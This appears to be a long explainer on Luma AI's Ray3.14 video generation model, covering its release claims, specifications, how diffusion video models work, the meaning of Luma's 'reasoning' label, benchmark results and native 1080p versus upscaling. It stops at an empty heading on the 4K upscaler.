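# Ray3.14: Luma AI's January 2026 update to its Ray3 video model

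## What Luma released in January 2026, and how a video model works

Ray3.14 is a video generation model from the California company Luma AI. It turns a written description or a still image into a clip a few seconds long, and it can also alter existing footage. Luma released it on 26 January 2026 as an update to Ray3, its September 2025 model, and offered it first in Dream Machine, the company's web and phone app. Luma also calls the model Ray3Pi, after the number pi.

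Luma was founded in 2021 and launched Dream Machine in June 2024. By that December the service had more than 25 million registered users and the company had raised $80 million, according to Amazon's *Luma AI announces new video model Ray 2 will soon be available* (2024). In November 2025, Luma AI's *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* announced a $900 million funding round and plans for a two-gigawatt computing cluster called Project Halo. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, led the round and is Luma's partner in the cluster. Luma says it wants to build "multimodal AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that works across text, images, sound and video. Its customers, though, are mostly advertisers, film-makers and other people who need footage, and Luma wrote the January announcement for them.

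### The announcement

Luma AI's *Ray3.14 is here* (2026) first promised native 1080p video, generation four times faster, and a price three times lower. "Native" means the model itself generates frames of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, without a second program enlarging a smaller picture. The announcement also promised better adherence to the prompt, fewer visual errors, and a steadier version of Modify Video, Luma's tool for changing existing footage while keeping its motion and structure. Modify Video would now accept clips of up to 18 seconds.

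In the announcement's list of changes, the speed and price claims both apply "at 720p versus Ray3" (720p frames are 1,280 by 720 pixels). Luma AI omitted that condition from its press release of the same day. There it listed native 1080p alongside the fourfold speed and the lower price, and said the trade-off between quality, speed and cost had been eliminated. Anyone who read only the press release would reasonably expect 1080p video in a quarter of the time and at a third of the price, although the announcement gives those figures only for 720p.

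The press release also claimed substantially faster generation than competing models, without naming any. *Ray3.14 FAQ* (Barona, 2025), Luma's help page on the model, puts the speed gain at five times rather than four, again at 720p. The page is dated 18 September 2025, the day Ray3 launched, so Luma seems to have rewritten an older page and kept its date. None of the announcement, the press release and the FAQ gives a generation time in seconds, so readers can't tell which figure is right.

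### Specifications and limits

Most of the technical detail that Luma has published for users is in the FAQ.

| Feature | Ray3.14 |
|---|---|
| Frame rate | 24 frames per second |
| Resolution | Draft Mode, 540p, 720p, 1080p; optional enlargement to 4K from 540p upwards |
| Clip from text | 5 or 10 seconds |
| Clip from an image | 5 seconds |
| Modify Video | up to 18 seconds |
| Extension of a clip | up to 30 seconds |
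| Looping clips | at 540p, 720p and 1080p, but not in Draft Mode |
| High dynamic range | for clips from text or images, but not in Modify Video |
| Native audio | no; users can add sound afterwards with a separate feature |
| Character references | no |
| Reframe | no |
| API for developers | no |
| Access | all subscribers; free accounts in Draft Mode only |

Draft Mode is a quick, cheap, low-quality setting for trying out ideas. High dynamic range video holds a wider span of brightness and colour than ordinary video files. A character reference is a picture of a person or figure for the model to reproduce in the clip. Reframe extends a picture beyond its original borders, for example to turn a wide shot into a vertical one. An API would let other companies' software call the model directly.

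Ray3.14 launched without Reframe and character references, both of which Luma already offered. Luma had introduced Reframe in May 2025. According to Luma AI's *News*, the company added character references to Ray3 with a release called Ray3 Modify on 18 December 2025, less than six weeks before Ray3.14. An advertiser who needed the same actor's face in every shot therefore could not simply switch to the new model, despite its speed.

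The FAQ is inconsistent about where Ray3.14 is available. One answer limits it to the web version of Dream Machine, while another confirms that it runs in the iPhone app. Adobe has since added the model to Firefly, its application for generating images and video, according to Adobe's *Create and modify AI video with Luma AI. Now in Firefly*.

### From Ray2 to Ray3.2

Ray3.14 came in the middle of a quick series of models. Luma previewed Ray2 in December 2024 and released it on 15 January 2025. Luma AI's *Introducing Ray2* (2025) reported that the model had ten times the computing power of Ray1 and produced clips of 5 to 10 seconds, extendable to 30. The preview, which Amazon published, had promised videos up to a minute long. The difference suggests that the specifications in Luma's launch material are a better guide than the headlines.

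Ray3 followed on 18 September 2025. Luma AI (2025) described it as the first "reasoning" video model, able to judge and refine its own output, and said it was more than twice the size of Ray2. Ray3 also introduced Draft Mode and high dynamic range. Luma announced native 1080p at the same time but initially offered it only to selected partners. Most customers got it four months later with Ray3.14.

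Luma released Ray3.14's successor, Ray3.2, on 9 June 2026. The name follows 3.14 if read as a decimal number. Luma AI's *Luma Introduces Ray3.2 Model & API* (2026) lists clips of up to 20 seconds at 1080p and up to 16 keyframes, which are still images that the user pins to chosen moments of a clip. Ray3.2 also brought an improved Reframe and an API, two of the things Ray3.14 lacked. Ray3.14 had been Luma's newest video model for less than five months. In late November 2026, the company's homepage still marked Ray3.2 as new.

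### How a video model makes a clip

One of Luma's demonstration prompts for Ray3.14 describes a penguin in business clothes passing through airport security. Five seconds of that scene at 24 frames per second is 120 frames. Each 1080p frame has about 2.07 million pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers for its colour, so the clip comes to roughly 750 million numbers. A model could in principle produce them all directly. Early image generators worked on pixels in this way, but researchers found the approach hard to scale up.

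Sander Dieleman explains in the essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) that most of the information in a picture makes no difference to what people see. In his example of a dog in a field, people can't tell one arrangement of grass blades from another unless the two pictures are overlaid, but they immediately notice a change of the same size in the dog's eyes. A model that uses its capacity to capture the exact position of every blade therefore wastes most of it.

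Modern systems therefore work on a latent, a compressed numerical version of the video. Engineers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder shrinks a picture or video into a latent and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. They train the pair to reproduce the original's pixels, to match the visual features that an already trained network extracts from it, and to produce images that another network cannot easily distinguish from real ones. The latent keeps structure but records texture only loosely. For the penguin clip, it would record where the beak and tie are, and the decoder would fill in the exact weave of the carpet.

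Dieleman describes an influential image autoencoder that reduced height and width by a factor of 16 each, leaving 256 times fewer positions to fill. Video autoencoders usually compress along time as well. Too much compression makes the latent hard for a second network to model, because it removes the regularities that network relies on. Designers therefore accept a less compact latent so that the second network can learn to model it.

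With the autoencoder finished and fixed, engineers train the denoiser, the large network that does the actual generating. They take the latent of a real clip, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, a survey of the field, give the usual training objective, which in plain notation is

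loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent, t measures how far the noising has gone, c is the condition (usually the text prompt in numerical form), and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the prediction. By training on a very large number of clips and noise levels, the network learns what videos look like well enough to separate picture from noise.

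Generation runs the process backwards. A text encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers, and the program fills an empty latent with random noise. The denoiser estimates which part of the latent is noise. The program subtracts a fraction of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner latent back into the denoiser. Each round is called a sampling step. The first steps settle the broad layout, a dark upright shape in a bright hall, and later steps add the details. After the last step, the decoder turns the finished latent into frames. Different starting noise produces a different penguin, so the same prompt can yield a good clip on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

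An ordinary diffusion model can't produce a sharp clip in one big step, because pure noise is compatible with every possible penguin clip. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then an average of them all, which is a blur. Over many small steps, the latent gradually settles on one clip. This is slow, because an ordinary diffusion model needs dozens of steps and each one runs a very large network over the whole video. Hu and colleagues name this repeated sampling as a main barrier to real-time use. Much recent research, some of it Luma's own, tries to cut the number of steps to a handful.

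A further technique, guidance, typically doubles the work. A denoiser that simply receives the prompt tends to follow it weakly, producing a plausible airport and perhaps no tie on the penguin. So at each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = u + w × (p − u)

where u is the prediction without the prompt, p is the prediction with it, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 the formula gives back p. Above 1 it pushes the latent further in the direction that the prompt suggests. Users get a closer match to their words, at the cost of some variety and, at high settings, of harsh colours and other artefacts. They also pay in computation: a clip with 40 sampling steps needs 80 runs of the denoiser.

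### Tokens, attention and the cost of larger frames

The denoiser in most current systems is a transformer, the type of network also used in chatbots. A transformer processes a list of tokens, and in a video model each token represents a small patch of the latent, which corresponds to a small square of the picture over a few frames.

Transformers relate tokens through an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the matches into weights, and updates the token with the weighted sum of the values. This lets a patch of the penguin's tie in the last second use information from patches of the same tie in the first, even if a suitcase hid it in between. Without a link like this across time, objects change shape or texture from frame to frame, a fault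 that Hu and colleagues call temporal flickering.

Comparing every token with every token takes a lot of computation. N tokens form N × N pairs, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the attention work. The number of tokens is proportional to the video's height (H), width (W) and duration (T), so Hu and colleagues put the computation for full attention on the order of (H × W × T)².

Suppose, for illustration, one token covers 16 by 16 pixels and four frames. A five-second clip at 720p then has 108,000 tokens, which form about 12 billion pairs. At 1080p, the same clip has about 243,000 tokens and 59 billion pairs. Attention therefore takes about five times as much computation for 2.25 times as many pixels per frame. Doubling the length of the 720p clip to ten seconds would quadruple the computation for attention.

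Total computation rises less steeply than that, because the other layers of a transformer handle each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Going from 720p to 1080p should therefore multiply the computation of a denoiser with full attention by between 2.25 and 5, if nothing else changes. Some models avoid full attention by alternating between attention within a frame and attention across frames, and others restrict it to small blocks of space and time. Even so, a speed measured at 720p can't be assumed to hold at 1080p, which is why the condition missing from Luma's press release matters.

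### What Luma has disclosed about the design

This description applies to video diffusion models in general. Luma has published little about how Ray3.14 is built, so applying the description to it is partly inference. Diffusion is the dominant approach to video generation. Hu and colleagues counted 321 papers on diffusion methods for video at the leading computer vision conferences in 2025, compared with 37 on autoregressive models, which generate a video piece by piece in sequence, and 21 on the older generative adversarial networks.

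Luma's statements about the models before and after Ray3.14 support the same conclusion. The preview of Ray2 described a "multimodal transformer architecture" trained directly on video. In July 2026, Luma AI's *Luma Runs Production Inference on AMD and Tensorwave* (2026), which discusses Ray3.14's successor, Ray3.2, described modern video models as pipelines of several networks. These include autoencoders, a denoiser, ControlNets, which steer generation with an extra input such as outlines or poses, and LoRAs, small sets of added weights that adapt a large network to a special task. Ray3.14 therefore very probably combines a transformer with a denoiser pipeline, although Luma's remark that Ray3 generates "both text and visual tokens" suggests that its system contains more than a plain denoiser.

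Luma has not published Ray3.14's parameter count, how much its latent is compressed, how many sampling steps it takes, or whether it uses guidance. These details would show how the model got faster. Luma AI's homepage, *Luma is your creative partner*, lists three technical reports, all from before January 2026. Two present training methods for generating in fewer steps, and the third evaluates the original Ray3.

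## What Luma means by a "reasoning" video model

None of those three reports is about reasoning, which Luma says separates Ray3 from earlier video models. The term comes from language models, where it describes a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more computation on each request. Luma has explained its use of the word only in general terms, in a press release, a product page, user guides and interviews.

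In the September 2025 press release, Luma AI wrote that Ray3 thinks through a request, plans the scene and judges whether its own output makes sense. It does this by generating text tokens as well as visual ones, "almost like a director sketching out a storyboard before filming". Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, compared earlier generators to slot machines. On its *Ray3* product page, the company calls the process a chain of thought and says the system judges early drafts and retries "until your quality bar is met".

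Reasoning was optional in Ray3. According to the user guide, *Ray3* (Barona, 2025), customers switched it on by choosing a separate model, Ray3 Reasoning, in the settings.

### The loop on one prompt

A prompt such as "a cook cracks an egg into a hot pan, drops the shell in a bin, then turns off the gas" describes events that have to happen in that order, and each limits what can follow. The shell must be empty once the egg is in the pan, and the flame must burn until the cook turns off the gas. An ordinary video model receives the whole sentence as one condition and denoises all five seconds of video together. It may well produce a good-looking video in which the flame goes out before the egg lands.

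According to Luma's description, Ray3 would start with text, perhaps a list of events with the state of the egg and the flame at each point. It would then sketch the main moments as visual tokens, generate a draft clip and compare it with the request. If the flame went out too early, Ray3 would revise the clip or try again. The details of this plan are invented because Luma's launch material doesn't include a real one. MediaPost's *Reasoning Models Enabling Brands To Generate 'Cinematic' Content* gives a simpler example from launch day. A user asks for a green light to turn red, and if the result looks wrong, Ray3 works out a better hue and moment for the change.

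Some of the visual tokens may be marked-up pictures. Gülen (2025) reported in *Luma AI unveils Ray3 reasoning video model* that Ray3 displays its own annotations, which mark, for example, a character that needs adjusting or a region to leave unchanged.

### Instructions drawn on a picture

Users can draw such marks too. According to Luma's guide to the feature, *Visual Annotation* (Barona, 2025), the user uploads a still image as a keyframe, marks it in an annotation window that has a paintbrush, ready-made arrows, text boxes and six colours, and then submits it. For the egg clip, a user might draw an arrow from the cook's hand to the bin and write "the hand drops the eggshell in here". Barona recommends placing short instructions close to where the change should happen and naming everything involved, as in "a laser beam comes out of the robot's eye" rather than "laser beam".

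The annotation therefore enters the system as part of an image, so the system has to interpret the marks as instructions and keep them out of the finished clip. A plain image-to-video model could easily treat a red arrow as an object hanging in the kitchen and animate it. Some component of Ray3 must connect words and shapes in a picture with actions. That component could be a language model that accepts images, or the video model itself, trained on marked stills paired with clean clips. Luma has not disclosed which approach it uses.

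In the Ray3 guide, Barona lists annotation as a benefit of reasoning. However, the annotation guide instructs users to select Ray3 and doesn't mention Ray3 Reasoning, so annotation seems to work without the reasoning mode.

### Planning the prompt before generation

Luma's description could fit at least three techniques: planning the prompt before generation, choosing among several clips, and planning inside the video model itself. They differ greatly in how much computation they need and in how well the word "reasoning" describes them.

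To plan a prompt, a language model reads the user's request and writes a fuller one that specifies the order of events, the camera movement and the physical details. The denoiser stays the same but receives a better description. This step adds little computation, because writing a paragraph takes far less than generating a video. Some developers think the intelligence in video models comes mainly from language models, not from training on video. One of them, who led the development of xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, argued this as a guest on the podcast Latent Space.

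Better prompts only help up to a point. For *VGI-Bench*, a benchmark of visual reasoning, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote "oracle" prompts that spelled out the solution to each task as explicitly as possible, so the video models only had to show what should happen, not work it out. Some models improved, but only to a limited extent, and models often failed to render the full solution even when the prompt contained it. The researchers say this is because fine movements are hard to specify in words and current models still struggle to follow strict rules and simulate physics. Even with a perfect written plan, the flame in the egg clip could still go out too soon.

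This kind of planning is the best-supported part of Luma's claim, since the company mentions both text tokens and planned sequences of events. Luma's advice to customers suggests that the planning doesn't go very far. *How Do I Use Ray3 Prompting Effectively?* (Roebuck, 2025), a help page from Luma's support team, tells users to write prompts like stage directions and to describe physical behaviour explicitly instead of assuming Ray3 will add it. A good planner would fill in much of that detail. However, the page covers Ray3 in general and doesn't discuss the reasoning mode.

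### Choosing among several clips

A system can also generate several clips from different starting noise and keep the one scored highest by a judge, usually a model that reads images and text. Researchers call this best-of-N sampling. It needs no change to the video model, and its benefit is easy to calculate.

Suppose one clip in four gets all the events right, and each try is independent. The chance that four tries all fail is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so

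P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

A judge that always finds a good clip if there is one raises the user's chance of receiving a good clip from 25% to 68%.

In practice, judge models make mistakes. He and colleagues compared the judge in their benchmark, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with human ratings. Given two videos, it picked the one people preferred 73.2% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, agreement was 47.9%, slightly worse than chance.

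Now let a judge hold a knockout among the four clips. If a clip is good with probability p, and the judge picks the good clip from a mixed pair with probability a, then the winner of a pair is good with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

For p = 0.25 and a = 0.732, this gives 34%. Putting 34% back into the formula for the final gives 44%. The judge's errors have wiped out more than half of the gain. (This is only an illustration, as a judge's accuracy on cooking clips could be higher or lower than on the benchmark's tasks.)

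Four clips also take four times as much computing as one. The table shows the computing used per good clip, counting one full-quality clip as one unit and the judge as zero.

| Method | Chance of a good clip | Computing per request | Computing per good clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip, no judge | 25% | 1 | 4.0 |
| Four clips, perfect judge | 68% | 4 | 5.9 |
| Four clips, 73% judge | 44% | 4 | 9.1 |
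| Four cheap drafts, perfect judge, one full clip | 68% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Four cheap drafts, 73% judge, one full clip | 44% | 1.8 | 4.1 |

Making four full clips for every request saves the user from watching the failures, but it wastes computing, even with a perfect judge. A user who generates one clip at a time and stops at the first good one needs four on average. Making drafts first does save computing. The last two rows assume that a draft takes a fifth of the computing of a full clip, in line with the price Luma advertises for Draft Mode, and that whatever happens in the draft also happens in the finished clip.

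Research on still images supports the use of drafts. *Flash-BoN*, a July 2026 paper, describes a method that produces many rough candidates by skipping denoising steps and network layers, picks the most promising through a tournament, and finishes only that one at full quality. Given the same amount of real time, it beat every method it was compared with. The paper also criticises the usual practice of counting only runs of the denoiser, which leaves out the time the judge takes. When all the time was counted, plain best-of-N matched or beat several more complex methods that check the picture repeatedly during generation. Those methods can also be improved. *An Efficient Test-Time Scaling Approach for Image Generation* reports matching the previous best method's benchmark performance in a quarter to half of the time by automatically shifting computation during the search.

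The calculation is optimistic because tries are rarely independent. A model might succeed every time on a quarter of prompts and never on the rest. Its average would still be one clip in four, but generating four clips per prompt would not help. Best-of-N works for prompts that a model sometimes gets right, and a prompt asking for a cook to do three tasks in order may not be one of them.

Luma's phrase about judging early drafts and retrying comes close to this technique, though it suggests trying again after a failure more than choosing from a batch. Luma has not stated how many attempts the system makes, what model judges them or how a user sets the "quality bar". Its prices are only weak evidence. *Dream Machine Credit System* (Celina B, 2025), Luma's December 2025 price list, gives charges for Ray3 at each resolution but no separate charge for Ray3 Reasoning. If the mode cost the same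 as ordinary Ray3, Luma either paid for the extra attempts itself or kept them few and cheap.

### Planning inside the video model

In the most ambitious reading, the video model itself works out what should happen. Researchers who study this treat the frames as the steps of a solution. For example, a model would solve a maze by generating a video of a ball rolling along the correct path. *V-ReasonBench* (2025) calls this "chain-of-frame", by analogy with a language model's chain of thought.

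Denoising goes over the whole clip again at every step, but it rarely corrected a wrong solution in the four open-source models that He and colleagues tested. They decoded the unfinished video at several points up to step 40 and checked whether the visible solution was right. Between one checkpoint and the next, fewer than 1% of cases went from wrong to right, and none did after step four. Changes from one wrong solution to another were more common, occurring in 24.8% of cases between steps 10 and 20. From step 20 to step 40, 90.6% of solutions stayed the same. If the early steps put out the flame under the egg, the later ones will probably sharpen the image without relighting it.

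Training can improve performance. He and colleagues also tested a version of the open model Wan2.2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on a million synthetic examples. Its score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks structured like the training examples, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure.

Another approach is to build one network that produces both language and pictures. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a 19-billion-parameter model of this kind. When asked to animate a picture of a lighthouse, it writes out its reasoning, then a shot plan, and then renders the video. Ray3's mix of text and visual tokens would fit this design and a language model connected to a separate video model equally well.

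Comments by Luma's chief scientist, Song Jiaming, make the single-network reading less likely. In an interview published by KrASIA as *Luma AI draws Saudi backing to pivot toward multimodal foundation models*, Song said that Ray3 might be Luma's last traditional video generation model. Song said future models would combine text, images, video and audio in one framework, which would give them stronger reasoning and let them "automatically detect inconsistencies", though Luma had already advertised a very similar capability for Ray3.

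The first of those unified models was Uni-1. YesPress dates its launch to March 2026 and describes it as a single architecture for text, images, video, audio and spatial data. Luma AI's *Plans & Pricing*, however, lists the updated Uni-1.1 only for creating and editing images, at 30 credits each. For video, the page lists Ray3.14, Ray3.2 and models from other companies.

### What benchmarks have found

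Researchers have published several tests of reasoning in video models since late 2025, and the models have mostly done poorly. *V-ReasonBench* tested six models and found a gap between how good their clips looked and how well they reasoned. *RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 40 types of rule-based task, from science to games. Google's Veo 3.1 did best, but every model showed limited reasoning. *RISE-Video* (2026) gave models an image and a text prompt and reported low accuracy for all of them, though they did better on colour, size and number than on other kinds of knowledge. *Lumos-Nexus* (2026) introduced a benchmark with eight categories, one of which tests whether a model can infer that an action prevents an event. This is harder than showing two events in sequence.

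*VGI-Bench*, from August 2026, has 27 tasks and 810 problems at three levels of difficulty. Each problem has a realistic opening image and a prompt stating the goal and rules, such as driving cars through a maze without leaving their coloured tracks. The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample problem and at least one failed. The scores therefore rank models on problems near the limit of their ability, and a score of 50 doesn't mean a model can do half of all reasoning tasks.

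The score is progress towards the goal multiplied by obedience to the rules. A rule that the video breaks x times scores 1/(x + 1). If a clip reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once, its rule score and final score are both (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. A clip in which nothing moves breaks almost no rules but scores badly because it makes no progress.

| Model | Overall | Changes over time | Structured puzzles |
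|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.6 |
| MiniMax H3 | 44.4 | 40.3 | 50.6 |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 29.5 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 36.6 | 34.8 | 22.9 |
| Wan2.7 | 35.7 | 36.8 | 24.5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 22.3 | 22.4 |
| Wan2.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 10.4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 19.1 | 28.7 | 8.9 |

Scores are out of 100. The tasks in the column for changes over time are the most similar to the egg prompt because they depend on the order of events. Even Seedance 2.0 scored below 50 in that column. Typical failures included a cup that stayed in place on a tilted laptop and a second car that appeared halfway through a maze.

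None of the nine models is Luma's, so the table can't show whether Ray3 reasons better than its competitors. The top performers named in *RULER-Bench* and *RISE-Video* also come from other companies. Veo 3.1 led *RULER-Bench* but came seventh of nine in *VGI-Bench*, so a good result on one benchmark would not be enough to show that Ray3 reasons better.

### Whether the label is fair

The argument for Luma's "reasoning" label is based on what the whole system does. Language models are called reasoning models when they spend extra computation on intermediate steps, and a video system that writes a plan, makes a draft, checks it and tries again does something comparable. It doesn't matter to a film-maker whether one network does all this or several. Annotation also suggests some understanding, since a system that turns a drawn arrow into a movement has interpreted the arrow. Research on drafts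 shows that checking them and selecting among them can improve results even when the generator stays the same.

Luma, however, has described the loop without publishing its parts. Its chief scientist said stronger reasoning would come in future models, and its support staff ask users to supply the physics. Some journalists treated the claim more cautiously than others. SiliconANGLE's *Luma AI launches Ray3, a next-gen cinematic video generation model* (2025) presented chain-of-thought reasoning as the model's main capability, while The Decoder's *Luma AI unveils Ray3, a generative video model with HDR support* put "reasoning" in quotation marks and attributed the claim to Luma.

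Ray3 Reasoning is probably a system that plans and checks, so "reasoning" is a defensible name for it. The evidence does not support the stronger idea that Ray3's video model understands cause and effect better than its competitors. A fair test would run ordinary Ray3 and Ray3 Reasoning on the same prompts with the same amount of computing, and count the clips in which every event happens in the right order. Luma's own quality ratings for Ray3 can't replace this test, because a clip can look excellent and still get the order wrong.

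### What changed with Ray3.14

Luma AI's announcement of the January 2026 update doesn't include reasoning in its list of changes, where the closest item is better prompt adherence. AnimationXpress' *Luma AI releases Ray3.14 update to reasoning video model* goes slightly further, saying that the update applies Ray3's reasoning engine "more effectively" to animation and professional work and follows details more closely. The article gives no measurement or explanation of the improvement. Better training of the video model could have the same effect without any change to the planning or judging. Luma's later price list shows no reasoning option for Ray3.14.

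Three weeks after the release, Luma's support team was still advising customers to keep prompts simple. In *Real Human Support in an AI World*, Toback (2026) describes trying to animate molecules forming bonds for academic projects at Duke University. A support employee replied that directing particular molecules to exact positions is "not really how AI video generation works right now" and recommended drawing the paths as annotations, which guide the model better than text alone. For prompts with several simultaneous instructions, the employee suggested generating one action at a time and joining the results with the Extend feature. Under this advice, the user would split the egg prompt into three clips and decide their order.

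## Native 1080p, upscaling and high dynamic range

Luma's list of changes in Ray3.14 starts with native 1080p and does not include reasoning. Luma already sold 1080p clips before January 2026, and any editing program can enlarge a 720p clip to 1080p. The value of the change therefore depends on how much better a frame generated at 1080p looks than an upscaled one.

### What a larger frame can hold

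A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels and a 1080p frame has 2,073,600, or 2.25 times as many. A pattern of alternating light and dark lines needs at least two pixels for each pair of lines, and a finer pattern blurs into grey or breaks up. A 720p frame can therefore hold at most 640 pairs across its width, and a 1080p frame can hold 960.

The visual-effects news site fxguide explains in *Ray3 brings 16-bit HDR generative video* that it tests video models with sailing yachts, partly because thin rigging lines tend to be unstable. A rope that is one pixel wide at 1080p is two thirds of a pixel wide at 720p, so it blends with the sky behind it and gets fainter and stronger as the boat rocks and the rope crosses from one pixel to the next. An upscaler that starts from the 720p clip has only this shimmering line as input.

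The simplest upscalers make each new pixel a weighted average of its old neighbours, which enlarges the picture but adds no detail. Newer ones are neural networks that have learned from real footage what hair, cloth and rope usually look like, and they add plausible texture. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a technical report on a current video model, includes an example based on Valentin Serov's painting *Girl with Peaches*. The model's upscaling stage sharpened the strands of hair and added texture to the girl's bow, the fruit and the tablecloth. The texture was more pronounced at four times the size than at twice.

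A native 1080p model invents the whole scene at full size. In a shot of a sailing boat, for example, it works out the position and width of a rope together with the mast and the waves. An upscaler has to work from a scene that another model has already generated. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) describes a live video system that generates at 832 by 480 pixels and enlarges the result to 4K. According to the paper, upscaling improves detail but can't supply content that the small video lacks.

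### The faults of each method

An upscaler's typical fault depends on its training. According to *AVSR-Diff* (2026), an upscaler trained to minimise the average error over-smooths the picture. As in one-step denoising, it produces a blurred average, so skin loses its pores and faces look soft. Adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish enlarged frames from real ones, restores texture but tends to make it flicker. Diffusion upscalers produce convincing texture, but they start from random noise, so they need extra mechanisms to keep one frame consistent with the next.

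*DTG-Restore* (2026) compared several upscalers on distorted clips. SeedVR and SeedVR2 tended to magnify wobbling edges and warping backgrounds. Upscale-A-Video and VEnhancer often invented fine textures that drifted over time, while STAR produced sharper details with occasional small jumps. *PixelWizard* (2026) also warns that errors in the low-resolution clip can carry over into the upscaled one as distorted structures. For example, a rope that bends wrongly at 720p will probably bend the same way in the sharper 1080p version.

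The typical fault of native generation is blur. *UltraGen* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that two leading open models, Wan and HunyuanVideo, often gave blurry results above 2K despite being trained on a range of resolutions. *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives one cause: the numbers that tell a transformer each token's position in the frame can become misaligned at high resolutions. High-resolution training footage is also scarce. And since a latent records texture only loosely, the decoder fills in much of the finest detail even in a native clip. A clip can therefore lack sharpness even when the model generates it at the full 1080p resolution.

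Researchers disagree about how much upscaling loses. Qiu and colleagues say it often fails to render fine details, and the *UltraGen* team calls the result "pseudo high-resolution content", but both teams were promoting an alternative. *Ultra Flash* (2026) is more favourable. Its system, which includes an upscaler trained specifically to restore the textures of AI-generated video, clearly showed single hairs, skin pores and fabric weave that older 480p systems blurred. A good upscaler is probably enough for a close-up of a face. Native generation should help most with things tiny in the frame, such as rigging, distant faces and lettering, because a lower-resolution clip may get their shape wrong.

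### What Luma sold as 1080p before Ray3.14

Only selected partners had native 1080p in Ray3, but according to Celina B.'s price list, ordinary customers could choose 1080p for the model by December 2025. Luma's help pages conflict on what those customers got. *Ray3 FAQ* (Celina B., 2025) lists 1080p among the "natively supported" resolutions but recommends generating at 720p in high dynamic range and upscaling to 1080p or 4K for the best results.

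The price list is more informative about how each model produces 1080p. For a five-second clip, 1080p cost exactly 10 credits more than 720p, whether the 720p clip cost 55 credits (Ray2 Flash), 160 (Ray2), 320 (Ray3) or 840 (Ray3 Modify). This flat fee is consistent with a shared upscaler that runs on the finished clip, since the computation it needs depends on the clip's length and size, not on which model made it. With Ray3.14, 1080p costs four times as much as 720p, which is within the 2.25- to 5-fold increase in computation that native generation should need.

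The 1080p video that Luma sold publicly with Ray3 was therefore very probably upscaled from 720p. This is an inference from prices, and no Luma document seems to confirm it. Luma could have absorbed the cost of native generation, but then the same 10-credit difference in four products would be a strange coincidence.

If Ray3 upscaled its output, that would also explain why Luma AI advertised the update as removing the need for "post-upscaling". In its announcement, Luma AI promises native 1080p across "core Dream Machine workflows", and Barona lists that resolution for clips generated from text or images and for Modify Video.

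### How models keep the computation down

For the five-second example clip, full attention needs about 5.1 times as many comparisons at 1080p as at 720p (59 billion versus 12 billion). Native 4K would double the width and height of 1080p, which multiplies the number of comparisons by 16, to about 945 billion, or 81 times the 720p figure.

Sparse attention reduces this work by skipping most of the comparisons. *UltraGen* divides the frame into a K × K grid of windows and compares tokens only within each window, which cuts the attention work by a factor of K². With a three-by-three grid, each window of the 1080p clip has 27,000 tokens, and the nine windows together need 6.6 billion comparisons, fewer than full attention needs at 720p.

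If the windows exchanged no information, a prompt for "a dog" could produce a separate dog in each one, as Hu and colleagues point out. To prevent this, their method adds a second branch that shrinks the whole latent, runs attention across it and enlarges the result. If it shrinks the latent by a factor of three in each direction, this adds only 0.7 billion comparisons. The network blends the two branches, giving more weight to the windowed branch and less to the whole-frame one as sampling goes on. It also shifts the windows between layers so that their borders don't show. The researchers reported a 4.78-fold speedup over the open Wan model they adapted.

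In *Radial Attention*, Li, Li and colleagues found that attention weights in video models fade as tokens get further apart in space and time, so a model can make fewer comparisons at long range. The attention work then grows with n log n, where n is the number of tokens. By that formula, going from 720p to 1080p multiplies the work by about 2.4 instead of 5.1.

A model can also save computation by starting at low resolution. *HiStream* uses four sampling steps, runs the first two at low resolution, enlarges the latent and runs the last two at full size. To check that this wouldn't harm the video, Qiu and colleagues blurred the results of the first two steps in an ordinary run, and the finished video was nearly indistinguishable from the original. Running the first two steps at 720p and the last two at 1080p would reduce attention computation by about 40%. This approach makes the line between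 native generation and upscaling less clear, because the same model generates the final frame at full size but enlarges a smaller picture on the way. Luma has not disclosed whether Ray3.14 works like this.

Splitting a clip across processors leaves the total work unchanged but shortens the wait. NVIDIA's *Scaling Video Training with Parallelism* describes two common methods. In ring attention, each processor holds part of the clip and passes its keys and values around a ring. With eight processors, each would hold about 30,000 of the 243,000 tokens in the 1080p example, and after seven passes every query has been compared with every key. The other method, Ulysses, divides up the attention calculations, called heads, that a transformer runs side by side. The processors exchange data so that each handles some of the heads for the whole clip. Decoding also has to be split, because turning a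 large latent into pixels takes a lot of memory. LMSYS's *SGLang-Diffusion* (2026) describes adding parallel decoding to its software for running video models for this reason.

Luma works with some of these techniques. In slides for the machine learning conference MLSys, Luma AI lists "sparse video attention" and ring attention among its training challenges, without connecting them to a particular model. For running Ray3.2, Luma AI said it preferred processors with enough memory to avoid heavier splitting, which moves more data between them. Neither source shows how Ray3.14 generates 1080p.

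### The 4K upscaler

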